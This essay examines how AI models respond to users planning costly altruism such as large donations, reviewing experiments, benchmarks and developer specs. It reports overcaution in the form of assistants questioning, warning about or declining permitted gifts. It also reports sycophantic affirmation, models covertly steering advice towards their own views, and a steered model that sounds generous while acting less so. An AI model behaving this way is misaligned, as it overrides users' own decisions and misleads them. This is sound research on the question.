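Mill's argument for liberty offers one possible explanation. He says that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at the least endurable, to him". The traveller is seeking her own enjoyment and presumably knows what she enjoys. The donor isn't seeking her own good, so her choice is much weaker evidence that the gift will be good for her. This difference justifies resistance only if her own good is the right standard. Her choice is still evidence of her aims and of her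 willingness to live with the loss.

The risk of exploitation is a better reason to question a costly gift more closely than a dangerous hobby. Other people gain from a donor's generosity, so some of them will lie to her, frighten her or make her feel guilty. Hardly anyone gains by tricking a person into climbing a mountain. An assistant therefore has good reason to check who will receive a gift and whether someone is pressuring the donor to give it. Fraudsters also sell investments, so the assistant should check an unfamiliar trading platform as carefully as an unfamiliar charity.

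Guilt is a weak reason for an assistant to question a donation. Some donors give because they feel guilty, but some people climb mountains because they can't bear that a brother reached the summit first, and some start companies to prove a former boss wrong. If an assistant doesn't ask climbers and founders about their motives, it has little reason to ask donors about theirs, unless they show signs of compulsion.

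Donors also get less feedback. A traveller who hates her trip will know within a week, but the woman may never learn whether her money bought any nets. This is a good reason to tell her more about the charity's results, but not a reason to discourage her from giving.

The assistant can look for signs that each of these reasons applies. None applies strongly to a donor who found the charity herself, has read about its results, is under no pressure and knows what she is giving up.

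True warnings can also mislead if only some people hear them. Mitchell, writing about targeted messages, argues that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead an audience even when the persuasion is rational. If an assistant warns donors about the security they will lose but doesn't warn travellers, donors may conclude that giving away £20,000 is more reckless than spending it on travel.

### Attitudes to paternalism

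People accept paternalism more readily for others than for themselves. Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping* describes an experiment in which almost 300 workers chose between restrictive and permissive versions of each of six policies, such as a strict or a suggested dress code. They chose the restrictive version 28% of the time for themselves, 38% for an average employee elsewhere in their organisation, and 65% for a middle-school student. The researchers think this is because people tend to believe others have less self-control and judgement than they do.

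The experiment was about workplace rules, so the percentages don't carry over to gifts. If the pattern does, it could affect how developers train assistants, because a rater who scores a reply to a stranger's message is judging what is good for someone else. She might prefer a cautious reply to the woman with £40,000 but resent the same reply to her own request.

Paternalistic help may also lower people's opinion of those who receive it. In another experiment, 200 participants read about identical refugee families. Some learned that a United Nations agency had given the families cash, and others that it had bought food and shelter for them. Participants who read about the cash thought the refugees had more self-control. Similarly, people who often saw assistants questioning donors might come to think that donors needed to be questioned.

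Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, ran a field study with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted milder interventions, which the paper calls soft paternalism, but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. However, they didn't always see those fully autonomous actions as reducing their own autonomy. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent leaves users in control just because few users complain.

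### One adviser for millions of people

According to most recent philosophical work on AI advisers, they should serve the user's own values. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) judge assistance by whether it helps a person advance her own life plan, and treat unjustified paternalism as one way assistance can fail. Unlike the models that use an altruism weight, theirs doesn't put everything in a life on a single scale. It also includes a right to a basic minimum in several areas of life. On such a view, a gift that leaves someone unable to buy food is more concerning than one that leaves her ten months of living costs.

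A person's values can change, which creates what Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the Anchoring Problem. Suppose the woman told her assistant in January that she wanted to build up her savings, and in June she wants to give half of them away. The assistant could follow her latest aim or hold her to the earlier one. Lang proposes that it instead reason with her, pointing out the discrepancy and helping her work out whether she has changed her mind or is having a lapse. This gives the assistant more authority than a flatterer has, but leaves the decision with her. To be even-handed, the assistant would also have to point out the discrepancy if she had planned in January to give the money away and wanted in June to keep it.

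Some users want an assistant to tell them what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which an AI acted as a moral arbiter of people's spending, careers and relationships, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. The users asked whether their choices were okay, the AI told them what they "must" do, and they often adopted its standards. The usual definition of paternalism hardly applies, because they asked for these verdicts. But a donor who gives, or doesn't, because an assistant said she could has still handed over much of the decision.

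The same adviser may be talking to millions of other people. Suppose a hundred independent advisers each push gifts up or down by around 5%. Most of these effects cancel out, and total giving typically changes by only about 0.5%. If everyone instead consults one adviser that pushes gifts down by 5%, total giving falls by 5%. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns of a "monoculture of advice", in which people's decisions resemble one another more than their values do. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) adds that averaged advice may gradually erode moral diversity by displacing judgements suited to particular communities, even if no single reply does harm.

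*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to a chatbot made people's economic choices more alike on average, even though the chatbot framed its advice in favour of what they were already inclined to do. If the same happened with large gifts, unusually generous people would probably give less and unusually cautious people more. But in the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, talking to ChatGPT made little difference to how much people gave.

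Uniform advice isn't always bad. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers objections to having one algorithm make all decisions of a certain type, and argues that the common ones fail and the rest aren't decisive. If one adviser led millions of donors to choose charities that saved more lives, few people would want a hundred worse advisers just for variety.

This defence is weaker when users can't tell which way the adviser leans. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions. The models argued well for whichever side they were assigned, with almost no trace of their own position, but when asked for advice, they covertly steered it towards that position. A donor who knows that her uncle disapproves of charity can allow for that when he tells her to keep her savings, but she can't allow for an assistant's leaning if she doesn't know about it.

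## How current models respond to generous plans

Donors can allow for an assistant's leaning only if someone has measured it. For charitable gifts, the leaning researchers find depends heavily on how they ask. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to divide £97 between a person and a malaria charity, it gave the charity all £97 in all 20 tries. When it advised real people on the same decision, it suggested giving £36.70 on average.

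### The £97 decision

The experiment had 572 participants after exclusions. About three-quarters of them entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5, a second discussed it with another participant, and a third decided alone. People in the first two groups named a provisional amount before the conversation.

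| | After talking to ChatGPT | After talking to a person | No advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| 95% confidence interval | £21.90 to £29.70 | £24.50 to £32.20 | £26.20 to £34.50 |
| Adviser affirmed the user's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Adviser challenged the user's plan | 0% | 3% | – |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

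None of the differences in donations is statistically significant. People who talked to ChatGPT gave an average of £4.60 less than people who decided alone, with a confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. So the conversations may have had no effect, or they may have cut donations by as much as a third. The data were only 2.4 times as likely if ChatGPT made no difference as if it made one. Caution that reduced gifts by 3% would have lowered the average by about 90p, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

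The high affirmation rates are not necessarily alarming, because an adviser could affirm a plan without praising it, simply by building advice on it, and that is often what a user needs. The 87% also covers every kind of plan, from keeping nearly everything to giving most of it away. The absence of challenges is hard to interpret too, because nobody makes a serious mistake by keeping or giving away £97 that she hasn't yet won. An assistant that never objects to such a plan might still object to the woman's £20,000 gift.

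ChatGPT's own choice was to give away the full £97, even when the researchers told it that it was an adviser, so the role alone doesn't explain why it suggested much less to users. Maier and colleagues think it accommodated each user's point of view. The human advisers suggested almost the same amount, probably because they came from the same population as the people they advised. A researcher who had tested only ChatGPT's own choices would have expected it to urge people to give everything.

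Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. They also thought it agreed with them more, and they found both kinds of adviser less manipulative the more the adviser agreed with them. ChatGPT also wrote more, about 525 words per conversation compared with the human advisers' 65, and was more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. It's therefore unclear how much of the trust came from flattery and how much from more detailed advice.

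### What models recommend when researchers ask directly

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. In the nine dilemmas where self-interest conflicted with the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought, the models favoured the altruistic option more often than people did. The other 13 set the benefits of an act against a moral rule, and the models usually favoured doing nothing, more strongly than people did.

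*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the 13 dilemmas included whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. Both tendencies could therefore affect the advice given to the employee with the falsified safety records. A model that leans towards altruism would encourage him to accept losing his job for other people's safety, while one that leans towards inaction would encourage him to keep quiet. An average over 13 dilemmas doesn't show which tendency would be stronger in his case.

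His wording could matter as well. In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most models, unlike the people, were biased towards answering "no", so reversing the question reversed their advice. Such a model would tend to discourage the report if the employee asked "Should I report this?" and encourage it if he asked "Should I keep quiet about this?"

Both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, as Dolan reports, but the version without this training did not, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This fits the suspicion that people who score replies reward caution. The models in the first study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now several generations old, and newer ones may have weaker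 biases or different ones.

Other researchers have used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to ask models how much people owe to strangers. The scale is a questionnaire on which people rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Five of the statements measure impartial beneficence, the view that people should promote everyone's good equally, even at great sacrifice to themselves. These include the claims that a person must give up a leg if nothing else will save someone's life in an emergency, that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure, and that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could help others a great deal. The other four are about harming some people to help more.

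*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024 on the scale. Because models are sensitive to the order of the possible answers, the researchers presented each statement in six formats, some with the scale reversed, and averaged the results. Ordinary people score 3.65 for impartial beneficence. Ten of the models scored significantly higher, up to 6.14 for one of Google's small Gemma models. But some of the most capable models of the time scored about the same as people or slightly lower, with GPT-4 at 3.64, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 3.15 and Claude 3 Opus at 3.13.

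These scores measure agreement with statements about duty, so a low score doesn't mean that a model would discourage the man who wants to donate. Someone who thinks that giving a kidney to a stranger is supererogatory should disagree that people are obliged to do it, but may still admire anyone who does. A very high score is perhaps more worrying, because a model that treats donation as a duty might pressure an undecided user.

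Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, came closer to testing advice. Andric told 24 models that they were advising a friend and made them choose between two options in each of 17 scenarios. For example, a friend with $100 could keep it all or donate it all, and a friend who saw a stranger drowning could wait for help or swim out. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time on average, with rates from 48% for Mistral Nemo to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

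The models also rated themselves on 15 statements, several of them about sacrifice, such as whether they generally favour helping many others over a user's comfort. Their average rating was 5.65 out of 7, which Andric converts to 77.5% and compares with the 65.6%. Andric concludes that models overstate their altruism, but the two percentages measure different things. Mild agreement with statements in favour of generosity isn't a prediction of how often a model will tell a friend to donate all of $100. It is safer to conclude that self-ratings are a poor guide to a model's choices, since the correlation between the two was weak and may have been due to chance.

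An earlier version of Andric's test, which may be more relevant to real conversations, included a third, balanced option, and every model chose it every time. Real donors nearly always have such an option, because they can give less. An assistant that tends to choose the middle might suggest £10,000 to a woman who proposes £20,000, and £20,000 to one who proposes £40,000, without any view about how much either should give.

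### How prompts and internal changes shift generosity

A model's generosity also depends on how it is prompted. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of Llama 3.1 in the dictator game, in which one player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. With no instructions about its character, the model gave 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described the player as generous, and 22.1% when the researchers changed that one word to make the player selfish.

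Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder separates these into features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as fairness. The researchers picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous prompt and the selfish one, then ran the model on one prompt with those features set to their values under the other. The model's giving moved strongly towards the other prompt's level, so the features help cause the behaviour.

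The researchers also combined the differences into a single direction and steered the model by adding that direction to its activations, or subtracting it, under a neutral prompt. Steering changed the model's behaviour in other games too. In a game about trusting another player with money, the model normally invested 16.4% of its funds, compared with 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Its answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so steering wasn't just making every number larger or smaller.

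Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered a different small model, Qwen 2.5, and raised its average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100. Steering it away from altruism worked less well, and beyond a certain strength the model's gifts began to rise again. Without any steering, Llama gave nearly half of its money while Qwen gave 15%, so it makes little sense to ask how generous AI is in general.

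Sun and Zhang also found that a model can sound more generous than it acts. In one game, the model had earlier cost another player $100 and could now pay compensation. As the steering grew stronger, a second model's altruism ratings for the replies tripled, but the payments rose by only half. When they steered the model towards forgiveness, it wrote more warmly about rebuilding trust with a player who had betrayed it, but sent that player less money. Anyone who judged an assistant's attitude to donors by its tone could make the same error as the second model, because an assistant might praise a gift and then write four paragraphs about emergency funds.

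Businesses that build products on these models routinely write instructions about the assistant's character. If one word can halve what a model gives, a bank that describes its assistant as a prudent financial adviser may be unintentionally changing the advice donors receive. This is only a possibility, because both experiments used small models that divided money themselves rather than advising anyone.

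### How models react to a user's plan

Users often announce a plan without asking what the assistant thinks of it. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (Peterson, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how models respond. Peterson took about a hundred actions that people had rated as morally good or bad, such as helping old people or lying to a partner, and turned them into 2,016 statements of intention. Six models from mid-2024 replied to them. Each reply scored +1 for praise or encouragement, 0 for neutral information and −1 for criticism, which included suggestions that the user reconsider.

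The models mostly praised what people approve of and criticised what people disapprove of. The correlation between their scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across models. This suggests that models of that period would have praised ordinary acts of kindness. It is weaker evidence of how they would have responded to acts that require a large sacrifice, because smiling at a friend and helping an elderly person require little, and the ratings didn't measure what the user would give up.

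One reply that Peterson quotes shows how a model can treat a moral commitment as a symptom of stress. In the prompt, the user felt overwhelmed and had therefore decided to be a feminist. Claude 3 Sonnet said it had no strong opinion about feminism, then recommended rest and counselling and advised against rash decisions. The prompt's odd wording invited this reply by presenting the commitment as a reaction to stress. But people do mention stress and grief when they explain why they want to give, and a model that focuses on those words could respond to the woman's distress and ignore her reasons.

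More recent work has measured whether models respect users' values when those values are unusual. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 20 models on six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their own lives. For each kind, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another scored the replies by deducting points for specific faults. Three of the six matter most for generous plans:

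| Behaviour | Average score | Highest and lowest developers, or models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not steering users away from their own values | 41.6% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 23.3% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 38.7% | Anthropic 60.7%, OpenAI 21.2% |
| Asking for missing information | 12.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66.9%, but 12 of the 20 models below 10% |

In the test on values, a user might care about palindromic numbers for their own sake and have to choose between an option that satisfies this preference and one that pays better. A reply lost points if it pushed the user towards the money. Although the models' scores were middling, Sturgeon and colleagues read the replies and judged that the models generally accepted such strange values. Anthropic's models did worst on this test and best at leaving decisions to the user. An assistant can therefore insist that a decision belongs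 to the user while clearly favouring one option.

The low score for asking questions matters because a question is often the easiest way to tell a planned gift from an impulsive one. These models mostly guessed at missing information instead. But the messages in that test left out something essential that any sensible adviser would have asked about. A request for a charity's donation page includes everything the assistant needs to help, so even a model that scored well might not ask a question.

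The test on values comes close to testing costly altruism, but its instructions deliberately limited it to choices that would make a large difference only to the user. A model that respects a user's sacrifices for a love of palindromes might still resist sacrifices for strangers. The reverse is also possible, since generosity is a far more familiar value.

### What the advice does to users

How much harm a biased assistant does depends partly on whether people follow its advice. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found that users often do as an AI suggests, though they end up no better off. In the £97 experiment, advice made no clear difference to what people did. These results could both hold if the advice in that experiment matched what people already intended to do. The amount someone named beforehand strongly predicted the amount they gave.

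If assistants mainly reinforce existing plans, their effect on generosity depends on what users are planning. Someone who half wants an excuse to keep her money will get one, and someone set on giving too much will get encouragement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found evidence of the first problem, mainly in people's intentions to make amends after a quarrel. A user who hears that she was right has less reason to apologise, but she won't necessarily give less to charity.

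The paper also reported that models affirm users more than people do. Maier and colleagues reasonably object that its human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where commenters are unusually ready to argue. In their own experiment, they avoided this problem by giving people and ChatGPT similar instructions, and ChatGPT still affirmed far more plans than people did.

Babin and Chauhan (2026) compared human and AI advice in economic games. According to Maier and colleagues' summary, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it. The average in the £97 experiment was also higher with human advice (£28.30 against £25.80), although that difference could easily be chance. The two studies differ on which adviser people prefer, possibly because participants in earlier studies of this kind mostly received a single message, whereas ChatGPT could answer questions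 and respond to what each person said.

*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and rated each for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion. The study did not look at donations separately, so these rates don't measure the risk for users who are planning a gift.

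About one conversation in 5,500 showed signs that a user had acted on Claude's words against their own values and regretted it. Typically, the user had sent a message that Claude drafted and then felt that it wasn't really theirs. The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to the same conversation to complain. The employee is particularly at risk, because if an assistant writes his report in more accusing language than he would have chosen, he may regret the wording even though he was right to report.

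Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. When the researchers tested a model of the kind developers use to score replies during training, it sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher. A developer therefore can't rely on approval to find out whether an assistant treats donors well, because donors may be pleased whether it flatters them or confirms their doubts.

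### A matched-request test

None of these studies shows whether models resist costly altruism more than equally costly choices that benefit the user. Maier and colleagues varied the adviser but not the person who would benefit. Andric's scenarios always set a friend's interests against someone else's, and Sturgeon and colleagues kept other people's interests out of their test of values. A direct test would send a model pairs of requests that differ only in who benefits:

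| Cost to the user | Someone else benefits | The user benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £20,000 of £40,000 in savings | A gift to a malaria charity | A trip round the world |
| A small risk of death and six weeks of recovery | Giving a kidney to a stranger | Cosmetic surgery with the same risks |
| The loss of a secure job | Reporting falsified safety records | Leaving to write a novel |

The two requests in each pair should otherwise be the same, including the user's age, income, dependants and tone. The pairs can't match perfectly. For example, someone who loses their job for reporting wrongdoing may find it harder to get another, so the novelist's request should mention an equally poor chance of finding work. The money pair matches most closely, so it would make sense to start there.

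The cost should also vary. A user with £40,000 who spends £2,000 a month could propose to give away or spend £2,000, £10,000, £20,000 or £36,000, which would leave her with 19, 15, 10 or 2 months of living costs. An assistant may treat gifts and holidays differently only when the sums are large. It may also object to both once the user would have almost nothing left, which would be caution about poverty rather than altruism.

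Each conversation should last several turns, because one question from the assistant is weak evidence that it is resisting the plan. If the assistant asks about the user's circumstances, a scripted user can reply that she has no debts or dependants, won't need the money in the next two years and has thought about the plan for a year. She then repeats her request. The main measures would be how often the assistant helps at each stage and how often it raises the cost again after she has answered.

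The people or models scoring the replies could easily introduce the bias that the test is meant to detect, so the researchers should replace every mention of the charity or the trip with a neutral phrase such as "the plan" before scoring. Scorers should record what the assistant did, using categories such as helping, asking, disagreeing and declining, and ignore how warmly it wrote. They should count the assistant's checks on the recipient separately, because a donor has more reason than a traveller to worry about exploitation. Scripting the user to say she has already checked both the charity and the travel company would remove most of that difference.

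Suppose that, in 400 conversations about a £20,000 gift and 400 about a £20,000 trip, the assistant questions the cost of 60% of the gifts and 35% of the trips. (All results here are invented.) The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 32 if the researchers vary the wording enough for the conversations to count as separate evidence. Suppose also that, after the user answers its questions, the assistant still objects to 30% of the gifts but only 5% of the trips. This second result is more serious because the assistant has the same information about both users' finances, so the remaining difference comes from who benefits.

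Another set of conversations should reverse the plan. The user says that she had meant to give the money away, or to travel, but has now decided to keep it. A sycophantic assistant would approve of both the gift and the decision to keep the money. An assistant that treats altruism as a mistake would resist the gift and welcome the change of mind. One that pushes people to be generous would do the opposite, and it might object to the trip as well. Without the reversed requests, researchers couldn't tell whether an assistant that readily helped with every gift was respecting donors' values or just agreeing with whatever it heard.

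The researchers should also ask both "Should I do this?" and "Should I drop this plan?", in case the model still leans towards "no". They should repeat the test with the instructions that businesses give their assistants, since a result for ChatGPT with no instructions may not hold for the same model inside a bank's app.

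## Choosing between helping, asking, warning and declining

A matched test could show that an assistant questions gifts more often than holidays, but not how often it should question either. Developers have to decide that, and their published rules only partly answer the question.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic sets out the values and rules for its AI model, Claude, in a document it calls a constitution. Claude may voice concern when someone plans a legal but dangerous activity or a risky personal venture, but the decision remains the person's. Anthropic also asks Claude to pay attention to people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

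The rule about danger and risk fits a climber or a start-up founder, but it doesn't mention anyone who accepts a loss for another person's sake. It extends easily to the man who wants to donate a kidney, since climbing can be much more dangerous. The instruction about wellbeing is harder to extend. Every large gift is a cause for concern if wellbeing means health and money, but perhaps none is if wellbeing also includes living by one's values.

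The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec leaves a similar gap. It compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who doesn't say yes to everything. The assistant may politely push back on a request that goes against the user's best interests, but should then respect the user's final decision. The passage doesn't explain whether someone who knowingly gives something up for others is acting against her best interests. A rational egoist would think she usually is, so a model that interpreted the passage that way would push back on nearly every sacrifice.

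Other parts of the same document count against that reading. When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants its models to assume that the user has the goals of an average, reasonable person and a weak preference for kindness and human flourishing. This gives altruism a low but nonzero weight, which could still mislead a model about unusually generous people. But OpenAI treats these assumptions as defaults for unclear requests, and a request to send £20,000 to a malaria charity is clear.

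In another OpenAI example, about unwanted moralising, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first raising ethical questions about the industry. It would be odd to help that user without question but make the woman defend her decision to buy mosquito nets. In a passage mainly about discrimination, OpenAI also asks the assistant to apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations, which supports treating a gift like a trip that costs the same.

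In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they feel incredible after two nights without sleep, are getting closer to "universal truths", and want the cheapest flight to Iceland for the next day. OpenAI doesn't want the assistant to help with the trip straight away, so its sample answer suggests rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one instead of looking up flights. The signs of mania justify this answer, so it should be the same if the user wanted to give the airfare to charity.

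A model needs a stronger reason to decline than to ask or warn. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the part of the Spec on the model's limits is meant to cover every reason the company's models should refuse. So a model can't decline to help with a gift merely because the gift seems unwise.

OpenAI's default on money and medicine is to give information instead of a definitive verdict. In one example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and the model mentions that index funds serve most people's financial goals better than individual shares. The equivalent remark to a donor, that keeping the money serves most people's financial goals better than giving it away, would be true but wouldn't help her, because her goal isn't financial.

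OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026 and reorganised it in October. The August changes were mainly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. The October passage about an angry email allows a model to mention possible regret, but doesn't specify how often.

OpenAI also doesn't want its models to settle such questions by working out what is best for everyone. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. If they chose which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for all its users. A model that follows this won't treat Singer's arguments as a reason to push the woman to give £30,000 instead of £20,000. But OpenAI still chooses, through training, how readily its models question a gift.

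### Raising what the user left out

Forethought's draft rules give an adviser more room to bring up other people's interests. In one of the note's examples, a senator's aide asks which of a dozen health bills to prioritise, given that the senator wants bills that can pass and that voters will like. A pandemic preparedness bill does badly on both criteria but could matter enormously. Forethought wants the adviser to answer the aide's question first, then mention the pandemic bill separately, without pretending that it meets the senator's criteria, and then return to the question. In the note's tests of such examples on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a couple of the models mentioned the bill, but only in passing.

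One objection is that this becomes preaching. Someone who asked a practical question gets a moral opinion instead, from a system that has the same conversation with many other people. Forethought concedes that the behaviour could easily backfire by seeming judgemental. Under its draft, whether the adviser should raise a new consideration therefore depends on how much is at stake and how receptive the user is likely to be. The adviser should hold back if the user would probably find the remark preachy or irrelevant.

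Holding back has a drawback, because the people who most need to hear an ethical consideration are often the least receptive to it. The manager who falsified the safety records would find a remark about safety much preachier than the employee would. The draft partly addresses this by making the adviser more willing to speak when the stakes are high. It also suggests that the adviser consider whether the user would be grateful, if only in hindsight. But the adviser has to guess, and one with strong moral views will probably guess that people will come to share them.

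All four of Forethought's examples involve someone who may be giving other people's interests too little weight. The woman is already giving up half her savings, so if she has overlooked something, it may well concern her own interests. The same method works here. An assistant can help with the donation, mention one overlooked point separately, and then stop. If it mentions four, it is lecturing her, however politely. The draft took a couple of days' work, and its author would want to check that a model trained on it didn't start questioning unimportant decisions too.

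### One message from a thousand people

Anthropic's constitution suggests choosing a reply by imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and asking how best to answer all of them. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 users each ask an assistant to help them send £20,000 to a good cause. Fraudsters have deceived 40 of them, and the other 960 are giving to genuine recipients. The assistant can help at once or first ask a question, such as how the user heard about the recipient.

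The question saves half of the fraud victims, so 20 people keep £20,000 each, or £400,000 in all. It also puts off 2% of the 960 sincere donors, about 19 people, because some feel accused and others take the question as a hint that the plan is foolish. Genuine recipients therefore miss out on about £384,000.

Whether the question does more good than harm depends on how we count that £384,000. A rational egoist counts it as a further gain, because the donors keep their money. An impartialist also counts the recipients' loss. If a pound is worth three times as much to the recipients as to the donors, they lose the equivalent of £1,152,000 while the donors keep £384,000, a net loss of about £768,000. By the present-aim standard, the answer depends on how much the donors care about the recipients. For a donor with an altruism weight of 0.5, giving £1 costs her £1 but is worth £1.50 to her in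 other people's gains, so each pound she doesn't give leaves her 50p worse off by her own standard.

| How the developer counts | Fraud losses avoided | The £384,000 not given | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donors' money only (egoist) | +£400,000 | +£384,000 | +£784,000 |
| Donors' aims, with an altruism weight of 0.5 | +£400,000 | −£192,000 | +£208,000 |
| Everyone's good (impartial) | +£400,000 | −£768,000 | −£368,000 |

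The egoist count would absurdly give a question so alarming that all 960 sincere donors gave up a score of £19.6 million, the best possible for a question that saves 20 victims. No developer would aim for that deliberately, but a developer that judged its assistant by how much money users kept would be using this count. So would one that relied on complaints, because fraud victims complain, while children in Malawi don't know that they have lost a donation.

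Choosing between the other two counts is harder. The recipients bear most of the cost of the developer's policy and have no say in it, which is a good reason to count them, though a developer could argue that an assistant works for its users, so only their aims matter. A developer may not have to choose. If a better-worded question put off only 0.5% of the sincere donors, asking it would be better even on the impartial count, by £208,000.

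The impartial count has a simple formula. For each pound that users ask to send, the question gains:

f × s − (1 − f) × d × (k − 1)

Here f is the share of users who are fraud victims, s is the share of victims the question saves, d is the share of sincere donors it deters, and k is how many times more the money is worth to recipients than to donors. In the example, this is 0.04 × 0.5 − 0.96 × 0.02 × 2, or −0.0184. Multiplying by the £20 million that the 1,000 users want to send gives −£368,000.

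The table holds s at a half and k at three, and varies the other two parameters. The last column gives the largest share of sincere donors that the question can deter before it does more harm than good.

| Fraud victims among the 1,000 | 0.5% put off | 2% put off | 5% put off | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −£149,000 | −£746,000 | −£1.94 million | 0.13% |
| 40 | +£208,000 | −£368,000 | −£1.52 million | 1.0% |
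| 200 | +£1.84 million | +£1.36 million | +£400,000 | 6.3% |

The first row uses the fraud rate from the earlier illustration about warning signs. At that rate, asking everyone is worthwhile only if the question deters fewer than about one in 800 sincere donors. Among the donors in that illustration who mentioned pressure to give today, 13% were victims, so asking them would be worthwhile even if it deterred up to 3.7% of the others. Among those who had been asked for gift cards, about 60% were victims, and the question could deter more than a third of the others and still be worthwhile. So an assistant does better to ask only users who show some sign of trouble.

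The example leaves out what the 20 rescued victims do next. If someone impersonated a malaria charity, the victim may still want to prevent malaria. If ten of the 20 then give their £20,000 to a real charity, asking the question does slightly more good than not asking, counted impartially, even though it puts off 2% of sincere donors. An assistant that spots a fake charity should therefore offer to find the genuine one. This doesn't help victims of romance scams, because the fiancé they want to send money to isn't real.

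The calculation also ignores the possibility that the question helped some of the 19 who drop their plans by reminding them that they need the money. And it leaves out the fraudsters' enjoyment of the stolen money, which a strict impartialist would count as a benefit but most people would refuse to.

Declining does much worse. Suppose the assistant refused to help any of the 1,000, and this stopped 30 of the 40 victims but also 10% of the sincere donors, while everyone else gave through the recipient's website. Those 30 victims would keep £600,000. But 96 sincere donors wouldn't give, at a net loss of £3.84 million, so the policy would do £3.24 million more harm than good.

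### What makes a question more or less worthwhile

An assistant can't measure the quantities in the formula for a particular user, but it can notice things that change them. If it doesn't know who the recipient is, or if someone is pressing the user to pay, fraud is more likely. Several warning signs together are less informative than they look because they often overlap. For example, a fraudster who demands gift cards will usually also demand them immediately.

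Each mistake is worse when it can't be undone. Suppose the woman gives £500 a month for 40 months instead of £20,000 at once. The total is the same, but she can stop after any payment, so the assistant has little reason to question her at the start. If she pays in cryptocurrency, she will probably never get the money back, so the assistant has more reason to question her first.

A user who decides in a hurry is more likely to have overlooked something, and a question is more likely to help her because she may not have asked it herself. But if another donor has promised to match every gift made before midnight, waiting until tomorrow could cost the recipients £20,000. The assistant should then ask its question immediately and not suggest waiting, unless the deadline looks like part of a scam.

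Asking is less useful, by contrast, when the plan is settled. A woman who has thought about her gift for a year has probably remembered her rent, so a question about it will seldom catch a mistake. It will seldom put her off either, but it will annoy her. The year of thought protects her less against deception, since a romance fraudster may have spent that time winning her trust. It therefore justifies skipping the question about her savings, but not the one about the recipient.

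Earlier advice also weakens the case for asking, as long as the adviser was independent. If the woman has talked to an accountant, the assistant is unlikely to think of a cost that the accountant missed. Talking only to the charity's fundraiser doesn't weaken the case, because the fundraiser has a reason to leave out the costs.

If the user has already checked the recipient against an official register, the assistant has little left to ask about fraud. If she hasn't, an assistant with web access should first check for itself and then ask only about what it can't look up, since a check she doesn't see is unlikely to discourage her.

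### When an agent makes the payment

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that confirms its plan before spending money. A user tells it to book everything for a business trip to London. Before starting, the agent lists the dates, the hotel area, a spending limit of $4,000 and a time limit of 24 hours, and asks whether these are right, but doesn't ask whether the meetings are worth the trip.

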